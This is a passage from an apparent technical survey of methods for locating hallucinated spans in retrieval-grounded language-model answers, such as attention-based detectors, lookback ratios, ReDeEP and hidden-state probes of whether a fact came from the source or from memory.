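where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training pushes this value above 1.4 for supported spans and below 0.8 for unsupported ones. To check a finished answer, the method masks one token at a time and flags any whose best match scores below 0.68.

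In the order example, a masked "delayed" should match the status field. A masked "Memphis" should have no good match, so the method would flag it. Paraphrase is less of a problem for this method than for string matching. In one RAGTruth answer, the method linked "found" to "located" in the source, and in another it linked "threshold" to "a certain value". It could likewise link "running late" to "delayed".

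It is weak at detecting contradictions. If the answer gave "15 December", the best match for "15" would probably be the 14 in the record, and the two might be similar enough for the error to go undetected. This would explain why, on RAGTruth, Yamada and Arase's method found 76% of evident baseless text but only 16% of evident conflicts. In one case, an article reported that a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, but the answer claimed that it had "urged" them. The method linked the two verbs with high confidence and did not flag the error.

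This makes the method better at finding free generation than at finding every unsupported statement. The invented storms have no counterpart in the source, but a miscopied date still does. Some contradictions also come from the model's memory, so the distinction isn't perfect.

The method scored 54.8 on question answering and 40.3 on summaries, below LettuceDetect on both. Yamada and Arase left out the data-to-text task, so the method's performance on JSON is unknown. The method is also slow because each token needs its own pass through the encoder. One author checked 588 supported words by hand and judged the top link useful for 77% of them.

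### Derived values, long sources and true additions

String matching would flag the "nine" in "in nine days" even when the context gives both today's date and the date of the event. Evidence alignment might link it to one of the dates without checking the subtraction. A detector that reasons in writing can do the calculation. Huang and Lane found that turning on reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's span F1 on business records from 0.32 to 0.53, but that gain covers errors of every kind, not just arithmetic.

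Long sources are a separate problem. The order record is one line, but a search tool may return many pages. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors and found that F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the source exceeded 5,000 characters. RAGTruth barely tests this, as its longest example has 2,632 tokens. If the software cuts the source to fit a detector's input limit, a statement supported by the missing part can look invented.

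Comparing an answer with its source cannot separate true additions from false ones. Neither "Memphis is in Tennessee" nor "storms closed the Memphis airport" appears in the source record. A detector that follows RAGTruth's rules should flag both, but one that uses its own general knowledge may accept the first. That would be helpful in a travel guide but a mistake in a summary that must contain only information from its source.

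### Reading the answer with another model

An *observer* is a language model that reads text it didn't write. A probe on an observer works like the probes described earlier, except that it uses the observer's hidden states instead of those of the model that wrote the text.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a source followed by a continuation. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop to predict whether the last sentence was unsupported. The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. In the order example, the probe would give one score after "Memphis" and would not show where the error began.

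The news scores are probably too optimistic. A GPT-4.1 model wrote the faulty sentences and was told to include a made-up detail, which often brings in new words. Measuring how many word sequences were missing from the source was enough to give an F1 of 0.78 on the CNN and Daily Mail data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found a similar gap between datasets. Its detectors all scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, which consists largely of deliberately generated errors, but below 0.7 on errors that models made naturally.

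O'Neill and colleagues also built a harder test, ContraTales, from 2,000 short stories. Its faulty endings logically contradict the story, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 on this test and word overlap scored 0.66, so the probe was detecting more than new vocabulary.

The probe may still have been partly detecting repetition. On ordinary text, it gave its lowest scores to repetitive passages. When O'Neill and colleagues added the probe's direction to a Gemma model's hidden state, 86% of the model's summaries contained hallucinations. Subtracting the direction lowered the rate to 35%, but 84% of the summaries then contained repeated text. The direction therefore seems to distinguish repeated from new content as well as supported from unsupported content.

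*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) applies the observer approach to individual tokens. Its classifier labels each token as sound, the start of an error or the continuation of one. The paper compares Mistral-7B's hidden states for its own RAGTruth answers with those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size, for the same answers.

Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens were onsets, so the detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector finds rare cases without raising many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.005. The best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's own. SmolLM2, the smaller model, did better than Mistral with the three classifiers that score a whole sequence of labels together, but worse with the two that don't.

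With so few onsets and a single training run, this is best treated as a tie. Both scores are also low for practical use. At its chosen setting, the best SmolLM2 classifier found only about 11 of the 57 onsets, and more than half of its alarms were false. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own answers, randomly chosen layers worked about as well as the ones Gupta and Buscaldi had selected, so the results provide little evidence about where in a model the signal lies.

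Even a tie between the two models affects how probe results should be interpreted. SmolLM2 had no access to the computation that produced Mistral's answers, so whatever it detected must have come from the text and its own knowledge of language and the world. At least part of the signal that a probe finds in a writer's hidden states is therefore also available to another model that reads the text. To show that the writer's states contain more than this, researchers need to compare them with a capable observer's states on the same tokens.

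Such a comparison could give a different result when the question is where the text came from. In the earlier Berlin example, the text is the same whether the writer used the passage or its memory, so an observer would compute the same hidden states and give the same score.

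## Does attention to the source show where copying stops?

Only attention heads can move information between positions, so if the "A-4471" in an answer came from the order record, one or more heads must have moved it there, directly or in several steps. A detector could therefore measure how strongly the model attends to the source and report an onset when that attention drops.

A model has to attend to the source to copy from it, but attention alone doesn't prove copying, because a head can attend to a token that has no effect on the answer. How well a detector based on attention works depends on how often attention to the source coincides with copying.

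### Heads that copy

The simplest copying mechanism is the *induction head*, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as part of a circuit of two heads in different layers. Suppose a model splits the order number into "A", "-", "44" and "71", and has just written "44". When the model processed the record, the first head added information about each token to the next position, so the position of "71" holds the information that "44" came before it. The second head, the induction head, attends to that position because it follows a "44", and raises the probability of "71". The circuit works on strings the model has never seen because it doesn't depend on what the number means.

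The 2022 paper also argued that induction heads play a major role in learning from examples in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* later found that other heads are mainly responsible for this learning, especially in larger models, but that doesn't affect induction heads' role in copying.

Some attention heads copy meanings instead of exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took one head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence and inserted it into a prompt without the repetition. *Token heads* raised the probability of the next token in a random string. *Concept heads* raised the probability of a word's second token, even though the output was inserted before the word's first token. Token heads mostly attended to the token they were about to copy, and concept heads mostly attended to the end of the word.

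Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and matching synonyms. Disabling the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense strings, but it could still copy English words. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

In the order example, the model probably needs token heads to copy "A-4471", but it could produce "running late" from "delayed" through concept heads. A detector that measured only the token heads might misclassify a paraphrase as the end of copying.

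### Heads that find the answer

An induction head continues a pattern that has already begun, but to answer a question from a long document, a model must first find the right passage. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified a small group of heads that seem to do this. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answered. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco.

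A head copies a needle token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same token the model is writing. Its score is

retrieval score = needle tokens copied by the head / all needle tokens

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head averaging above 0.1 a *retrieval head*. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored zero.

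Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads made every model fail more than half of the needle test, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently, but it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge instead of eating the sandwich. Disabling these heads also reduced Mistral-7B's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, but barely affected its scores on questions it could answer from memory without written reasoning.

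These experiments show that losing access to the source can make a model invent an answer, but not that ordinary inventions begin this way. The model might invent the storms in Memphis even if every retrieval head is working, because the record contains no cause to retrieve.

The retrieval score also counts only exact copying, so a head that helps turn "delayed" into "running late" gets no credit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention each head pays from the question to the relevant passages:

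score = total attention from question tokens to relevant passages / number of question tokens

Choosing the heads took just 70 realistic examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the new top 32 heads were also in the top 32 under the original score. Disabling the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while disabling the original set did much less harm. *DySCO* (2026) uses the new heads during generation to help models reason over long texts.

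This score measures attention from the question, before the model has written anything, so it can't by itself locate the point where an answer departs from its source. It can identify attention heads that find evidence, but someone would still have to show that these heads behave differently when the departure happens.

Retrieval heads also exist in more recent models, though they seem to matter more in some than others. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal responses over responses written with the retrieval heads disabled. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a long-input benchmark from 46.4 to 48.7. Qwen3-8B improved only from 44.7 to 45.6, and disabling random heads instead worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki found larger gains in models whose retrieval ability is concentrated in fewer heads, so a detector that relies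 on a short list of heads may suit Llama-3.1 better than Qwen3.

### Recall runs alongside copying

The evidence suggests that a model can copy from the source and recall from memory at the same time, so a drop in copying is not a clear sign that recall has taken over.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the components responsible for copying an answer from a passage and those responsible for recalling one from memory. To study copying, they gave models passages containing a plausible false answer. One passage put Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so a model that answered "New York" had to have taken it from the passage. To study recall, they replaced the answer in the passage with something implausible, such as a dash, so that the model would ignore the passage and answer from memory.

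They then replaced the outputs of individual components with outputs from an unrelated prompt and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Replacing about ten attention heads removed almost all the probability of a copied answer. For recalled answers, this required replacing more than 30 heads, and feed-forward layers mattered more. The most important components for copying and for recall overlapped little.

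Attention heads can also supply recalled facts. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used a method that traces an answer's score back through the network and gives each head a share of the credit. They compared each head's credit in two settings:

difference = average credit when answering from an altered passage − average credit when answering without a passage

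They called the 100 heads with the highest values *in-context heads* and the 100 with the lowest *parametric heads*. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the in-context heads mainly hurt answers drawn from a passage, while disabling the parametric heads mainly hurt answers from memory. The two sets can't overlap because they come from opposite ends of one ranking, so the lack of overlap alone isn't evidence that the model copies and recalls through separate mechanisms.

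The separate routes for copying and recall can be active at the same time. Basu and colleagues found that when a model answered from memory, an attention head that normally attends to the answer in the passage still attended strongly to the token that had replaced that answer. Increasing the attention to that token made the model give the passage's version in 92% of cases, and disabling the main feed-forward layers for recall did so in 68%. The passage had evidently been available to the model, and the answer depended on the balance between the passage's influence and memory's.

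Training can shift that balance. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to quote their sources more. These models relied less on memory, but their internal representations of the source's content changed little. Long and colleagues also compared the six models in RAGTruth and found that in question answering, the models that copied more hallucinated fewer words. With only six models, this is a weak correlation, and it doesn't show where in an answer the errors fall.

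The experiments by Basu and colleagues involve two conflicting answers to the same question. In the order example, the record contains no cause that could conflict with "storms", so the attention pattern might look quite different from that of a model that overrides a passage.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector from a simple measure of how much each head attends to the source compared with the model's own answer. Suppose the source has N tokens, the answer so far has n, and a head gives a share *a* of its attention to the source and the rest to the answer. The average attention per token is a/N for the source and (1 − a)/n for the answer. The *lookback ratio* is

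ratio = (a/N) / (a/N + (1 − a)/n)

For example, if 100 source tokens share 0.6 of the attention and 20 generated tokens share 0.4, the average attention per token is 0.006 for the source and 0.020 for the generated text. The ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.020), or about 0.23. It is below 0.5 even though the source receives most of the attention, because the source has five times as many tokens.

The ratio can also change when the head's division of attention does not. If the source keeps its 0.6 share, the ratio rises as the answer grows:

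| Generated tokens | Attention per source token | Attention per generated token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.080 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.75 |

Not every head's ratio drifts like this. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5 at any length. But if a head always gives much of its attention to the last few words, its ratio will tend to drift upward, because the average includes more and more generated tokens that get little attention. The ratio also depends on the length of the source. In the worked example, it would be 0.03 with 1,000 source tokens instead of 100.

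A fixed threshold on one head's ratio would therefore locate an onset poorly. A classifier that combines many heads can correct for some of the drift, but it may also use the drift as a proxy for position. That would raise its score on data like RAGTruth, where errors in two of the three tasks tend to come late.

Lookback Lens is a linear classifier, like the probe described earlier. Its input is the ratio for every head, averaged over a stretch of text, and its output is the probability that the text is sound. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so its input is 1,024 numbers. Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on the model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated text, and its judgments agreed with human ones 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

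The classifier was tested on two kinds of input. The first was spans already annotated as entirely sound or entirely hallucinated. The second was windows of eight tokens, which counted as hallucinated if they contained any hallucinated text. The table gives AUROC for detectors trained on question answering. The comparison detector reads hidden states from layer 28.

| Text to classify | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
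|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | questions | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Marked spans | summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Eight-token windows | questions | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Eight-token windows | summaries | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The detector scores well on marked spans, but there someone has already found where each error starts and ends. Windows are closer to real use, and on them the ratios transferred poorly to a new task, though better than hidden states did. Even the 0.87 may be optimistic, because when Chuang and colleagues trained and tested the detector on question answering with the larger Llama-2-13B, it scored 0.93 on marked spans but only 0.64 on windows.

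A window also gives only a rough location. A window that ends with "because" has the same label as one that contains the whole phrase about storms. Each window is eight tokens long, about the length of the typical hallucinated span that Snel and Oh measured, so a high-scoring window could begin well before the error or in the middle of it.

A more basic problem is that the model computes its attention before it chooses the next token, including the first invented one. In the order example, the attention pattern after "December" is the same whether the model then ends the sentence or writes "because". That pattern might show that the model is likely to invent something, but not whether it does. The choice of "because" affects attention only from the next step onward.

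Chuang and colleagues therefore used the detector to choose between whole continuations. The model wrote eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector picked the one it rated most likely to be accurate. This raised the share of accurate summaries on another news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with an entailment model, which compares only the texts, gave 59.0%, though that model was trained on far more data. Attention helped avoid errors, but no more than a good comparison with the source did.

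### Moving the detector to another model

The head at a given position, such as head 13 in layer 30, may copy from the source in one model and do something else in another. Chuang and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from the heads of Llama-2-13B to those of Llama-2-7B. A detector trained on the smaller model then scored 0.74 to 0.81 on the larger model's marked spans, and about 0.6 on windows.

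In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared lookback ratios without such a map. They used the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found almost no correlation (0.04) between heads with the same number.

Their own detector, LEMON, is designed not to depend on how the heads within a layer are numbered. It represents the text as a graph in which each token is a node and the attention between two tokens is a link. A neural network passes information along the links and scores each token as the model writes it. LEMON also uses the probability the model gave each token it wrote.

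Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained each detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for all six. The data were RAGTruth's three tasks with token-level labels, some of which came from another language model. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector, tested on an unseen model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON's network with token probabilities only | 0.645 |
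| Token probability alone | 0.598 |
| Lookback Lens with its heads matched across models | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |

Lookback Lens did little better than guessing, but this test measured how well it transfers to an unfamiliar model. Its score of 0.515 doesn't show how well it works on the model it was trained for, and isn't comparable to the 2024 scores because they measure different things.

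LEMON clearly improves on Lookback Lens in this setting, but less of the improvement comes from attention than the headline comparison suggests. The same network scored 0.645 without attention data, and adding attention raised that by about five points.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested LEMON on questions that models answered from memory, with no source. It averaged 0.677, close to its score on RAGTruth. A model can't stop attending to a source it doesn't have, so LEMON must be using other signs of error, such as uncertainty or unusual attention within the answer. These signs may help catch mistakes, but a high LEMON score isn't evidence that the model has just stopped copying.

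### ReDeEP

Lookback ratios measure how much a model attends to the source, but not how much it adds from memory. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both.

The first measure, the *external context score*, comes from heads that tend to copy. For each token in the answer, it takes the 10% of source tokens to which a head attends most, averages their final hidden states, and compares the average with the final hidden state of the answer token:

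E = cos(average state of attended source tokens, state of answer token)

When the model writes "delayed", a copying head should attend to the status field, and the two states should be similar. When it writes "Memphis", the most-attended tokens might be the date or the order number, and the similarity should be lower. The calculation always uses the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention, even if the source receives little attention overall. E therefore measures whether the attended text resembles what the model is writing, while the lookback ratio measures how much attention goes to the source.

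The second measure, the *parametric knowledge score*, estimates how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It converts the hidden states before and after the layer into probabilities for the next token, using the matrix that normally does this at the end of the network. It then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

P = JSD(probabilities before the layer, probabilities after it)

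JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the layer changes nothing and grows as the predictions move apart. ReDeEP adds the P values from selected late layers and subtracts the E values from selected copying heads:

token score = α × (sum of P) − β × (sum of E)

The positive weights α and β come from a regression on labeled answers. A high score means late feed-forward layers changed the prediction a lot while the attended source text did not resemble the answer.

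In RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads had a higher average E in sound answers than in faulty ones. Late feed-forward layers had a higher P in faulty answers. Sun and colleagues also disrupted the copying heads and amplified the selected feed-forward layers. After either change, sound answers were less likely than after the same change to other components.

As a detector, ReDeEP did slightly better than earlier methods on RAGTruth. A second version scores chunks of text instead of tokens. The results, in AUROC, were:

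| Dataset and model | Best other method | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.795 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.842 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.735 |

All of these scores are for whole answers. Even the token version averages its scores over the answer before the test, so the results don't show whether the highest-scoring tokens are the incorrect ones. In the order example, ReDeEP could correctly flag the answer and still give its highest score to "should".

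The chunk version does better in five of the six rows. It uses attention to pair each part of the answer with a part of the source, then measures the pair's similarity with a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the same information a text-only detector uses.

None of the other methods in the table was trained on RAGTruth to compare an answer with its source. ReDeEP's best F1 scores for identifying faulty answers ranged from 71 to 76, depending on the model. Niu and colleagues' trained detector reached 78.7 on answers from all six of their models. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that ReDeEP found errors that careful reading would miss.

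The parametric knowledge score is also hard to interpret because it measures how much a layer changes the prediction, regardless of what the change is. A layer that raises "delayed" from 10% to 60% can get the same score as one that does this for "storms", although only the first change supports the source. Basu and colleagues found that the last feed-forward layer in Llama-3-8B was important when the model answered from a passage, so a high P in a late layer isn't necessarily a sign of recall.

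*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces both measures with scores based on *semantic entropy*, which is high when a model's possible answers differ in meaning. A probe estimates this entropy from the model's hidden states. One score compares the entropy at the answer token with the entropy at the attended source tokens, and the other measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the entropy. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over ReDeEP. However, the new scores are less direct evidence of where an answer came from, because entropy can be low for recalled content and high for source content that can be interpreted in several ways.

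### Attending to a source without using it

Attention weights are only part of what a head contributes. For each position it attends to, the head multiplies the weight by a *value vector*, which it computes from that position's hidden state:

head output = sum over positions of (attention weight × value vector)

An attention weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector more than twice as long as a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 does (0.2 versus 0.09). Feucht and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, but that still leaves out the vector's direction and what later layers do with it.

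Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the input, which often carries little useful information. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token while a model was hallucinating. The lookback formula only separates tokens the model received from tokens it generated, so it counts attention to the first token as attention to the source. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token gets a ratio of 0.23, the same as a head that puts 0.6 on "delayed".

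Kahardipraja and colleagues compared two ways of choosing heads. They chose their in-context heads by following each head's effect on the output, and the others from attention alone, using a retrieval score like that of Wu and colleagues. Disabling 20 in-context heads hurt answers about as much as disabling 100 of the others. Attention did identify heads that mattered, but far less efficiently.

A head can also attend to the source while the model copies the wrong part of it. Wu and colleagues saw this without disabling any heads. The retrieval heads were active but focused on irrelevant text, which the model then copied. If a tool returned records for two orders, a model might attend closely to the second record and give that order's delivery date as the date for the first. Its lookback ratios could look normal. The answer would be wrong, but the model would still be copying, so a detector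 of free generation arguably should not flag the answer.

In other cases, the head attends to the right place but the information has no effect on the answer. Basu and colleagues saw this when models answered from memory. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for RAGTruth, where they attribute hallucinations more often to the model losing information that its copying heads had attended to than to those heads failing to attend to it. If they are right, many errors begin without any drop in attention to the source. Attention may still help find the passage an answer could have come from, and Basu and colleagues use a single head to do that, but the model may not have used that passage.

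Grounded text can also be mistaken for invention, because it doesn't always require fresh attention to the source. An attention head can carry over information about several tokens at once. Concept heads, for example, raise the probability of a word's second token before the first appears. The model can then finish the word with little further attention to the source.

The model can also copy from earlier in its own answer. Suppose the answer about the parcel continues, "You can track A-4471 online." An induction head can take the number from the answer's first sentence instead of the record. Attention to the record and the lookback ratio may then fall, even though the number is still grounded.

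If the next sentence mentions Memphis again, the same head can copy the city from the first sentence too. The model then copies a grounded number and an invented city in the same way, from its own earlier words. To tell them apart, a detector would have to trace each one back to its first appearance and check whether it came from the record.

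## Can hidden states show whether a fact came from the source or from memory?

Attention weights show which tokens a model attended to, but its answer depends on everything that the attention heads and feed-forward layers add to the hidden state. That state may differ depending on whether a fact came from the source or from memory, and a probe might be able to detect the difference.

To train such a probe, researchers need examples whose origin they already know. Human annotators can't supply them because, as in the Berlin example, the text looks the same whether the fact came from the source or from memory. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) splits long answers into single statements and counts a statement as parametric if it adds information that the context lacks. This label records whether the context supports a statement, so it would mislabel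 every recalled fact that the context also contains.

Researchers therefore have to create situations in which they know where a fact came from. Most either make the source contradict the model's memory or ensure that only one of the two can supply the answer.

### Setting the source against memory

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, asked models to complete simple facts, such as who owns OneDrive. If a model answered "Microsoft", they gave it a false statement followed by the same unfinished sentence: "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by". A model that continued with "Toyota" had used the context, and one that continued with "Microsoft" had used its memory. They discarded all other answers. They chose false answers to which the model assigned a very low probability, so it was very unlikely to have recalled them from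 memory.

They then trained linear classifiers on the outputs that attention and feed-forward layers produced as the model read the prompt. They trained each classifier on some kinds of fact, such as geography, and tested it on a different kind. The best classifier reached 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, using outputs from Pythia-1.4B at the end of the unfinished sentence. Accuracy stayed near 50% at the first token of the prompt, as expected, because that token comes before the false word.

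Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama-3-8B passages that either agreed or conflicted with its memory. Just before the first word of the answer, a probe could distinguish the two cases with about 90% accuracy. A second probe predicted whether the answer would come from the passage or from memory. It worked best around layer 16, slightly later than the layers where the conflict was easiest to detect, so the model may select between the two after detecting the conflict.

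These labels also reflect things other than the answer's origin. Tighidet and colleagues found that the model was more likely to answer from memory when the subject was mentioned more often in a large text collection. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that each unit of log-popularity lowers the odds of following the context by 31% to 40% when context and memory conflict. A probe could therefore predict the labels fairly well by detecting how familiar the subject is. It could also detect whether the model is about to repeat the previous sentence, since "Toyota" completes an exact copy of it.

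The results were also somewhat unstable. Tighidet and colleagues had far more context answers than memory answers and kept a random subset to balance them. In some cases, accuracy varied across subsets with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

The main limitation for ordinary answers is that conflicts between the context and the model's memory are uncommon, and the order example has none. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cases where the context agrees with memory or is unrelated to it.

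### Leaving only one source available

Brink and colleagues built a dataset called AttriWiki that avoids conflicts. It consists of short Wikipedia passages, each arranged so that the model can get a name from only one place:

1. Software finds the names in about 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o-mini chooses up to three per passage, leaving out quantities and exact dates.
2. Three prompts test whether the model already knows each name. One is a dialogue in which a speaker can't remember it, one is a direct question, and one is the passage cut off just before the name. For a passage on the Battle of Evesham, the question asks who was king of England, and the answer is Henry III. A single correct reply counts as knowing.
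3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the passage without it, so the name has to come from memory. If the model doesn't know it, the name stays and GPT-4o-mini removes a different one, so that both kinds of passage show signs of rewriting.
4. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named".
5. While the model completes the sentence, software records the hidden states from every layer at two positions, the first generated token and the last token of the name.

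The three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each recalled about half of the names. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model without hand labeling.

The main probe uses all the layers. It learns a weight for each one, blends their hidden states, and applies the usual formula to the result:

blended state = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

p(memory) = σ(w · blended state + b)

The weights α are positive, sum to one, and are learned together with w and b. Brink and colleagues compared this probe with one that reads only the final layer and another that replaces the linear formula with a small neural network. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and the ranges cover the three models.

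| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, weighted layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Neural network, weighted layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

At the first generated token, the largest weights fell on layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen.

The linear probe with weighted layers also worked on other data without retraining. It labeled 92% to 99.6% of answers correctly on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, and 96% to 99.6% on WebQuestions, where there is no passage. On conflict prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, while a probe trained on conflicts scored 0.64 to 0.76. This comparison favors the AttriWiki probe because it reads the state after the model has chosen its first answer token, while the other probe reads the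 state at the last token of the prompt.

Its performance on conflict prompts also depended heavily on the subject. On facts about companies and products, it scored only 0.37 for Mistral and 0.54 for Llama. Brink and colleagues attributed this to AttriWiki containing almost no facts about who owns which product.

A looser label is whether the model probably saw a document in training. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 with passages from after February 2018. They ran each model with and without the passage and measured how the last token's hidden state changed. This separated old passages from new ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, but did no better than chance on another benchmark. A model that saw a document in training may still not be recalling it when it answers, and Yu and colleagues state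 that their method can't certify the source of any single answer.

### What else the probe could be reading

AttriWiki changes two things at once, whether the model knows the name and whether the passage contains it. That gives four possible combinations, and the training data covers two of them:

| | Name in the passage | Name not in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the name | both could supply it; not in the training data | labeled "memory" |
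| Model doesn't know the name | labeled "context" | neither can supply it; not in the training data |

A probe could therefore score well by detecting how familiar the name is, or whether it has already appeared, rather than where the model got it. Brink and colleagues ran several checks for such shortcuts.

They first tested classifiers that saw only the passage text. These reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording of the passages helps predict where an answer came from, but not well enough to explain the probe's scores. A stronger text-only baseline would also see the model's answer and check whether the name in it appears in the passage. Because of how the dataset was built, this baseline should classify nearly all the examples correctly, though it would need to allow for variants, since 10% to 12% of the answers matched the name only in meaning. The probe's score of 0.96 is therefore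 no evidence that the hidden states contain more information than the text does.

The results on SQuAD and WebQuestions have a similar weakness. Every SQuAD example has a passage and is labeled "context", while every WebQuestions example has no passage and is labeled "memory". A probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would get a perfect score on both. To test for this, Brink and colleagues added unrelated paragraphs to questions that the models could answer from memory. The probe still labeled 92% of the answers "memory", so it was not relying only on whether a passage was present.

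It is harder to rule out that the AttriWiki probe detects whether the model has a fact in memory, rather than whether the answer came from there. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a probe that separates facts Llama-3.1-8B has in memory from facts it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.953, before the model generates any text. If the AttriWiki probe relied on such a signal, it should output "memory" whenever the model has the answer in memory. But when the answer was in both memory and the passage, the probe labeled 87.1% of answers "context". Brink and colleagues conclude that the models tend to use the passage rather than memory in such cases. They may be right, but nobody has independent labels for those answers, and a probe that only detected repeated names would give much the same result.

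In the most revealing check, Brink and colleagues planted the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the neural network's to 0.541. If all these answers came from memory, as the design implies, the linear probe wrongly labeled about 28% of them "context", compared with 8% for ordinary unrelated paragraphs. Repetition clearly affects the probe, but some of those "context" labels may be correct, since seeing a name can make a model more likely to write it, and they did not verify that the paragraphs were irrelevant.

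Repetition can't be the whole explanation either. In the conflict data, the label depends entirely on whether the model repeats the planted word, so a perfect repetition detector would score 1.0, but the linear probe scored 0.77 to 0.81. The probe most likely picks up something related to origin as well as a fair amount of repetition. The neural network did slightly better on AttriWiki but much worse on the planted answers, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler probe.

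The model also made more errors when the probe indicated that it had used the wrong source. Its error rate was up to about 70% higher when it needed its memory but the probe indicated an irrelevant passage, and about 30% higher when it needed the passage but the probe indicated memory. It still made many errors when the probe indicated the right source.

### Changing the state and watching the answer

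A probe can read information that the model never uses. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal record of where an answer came from has any effect, using 155 simple facts and four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to report whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document gives the capital or describes snow on the hills, but it reports "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

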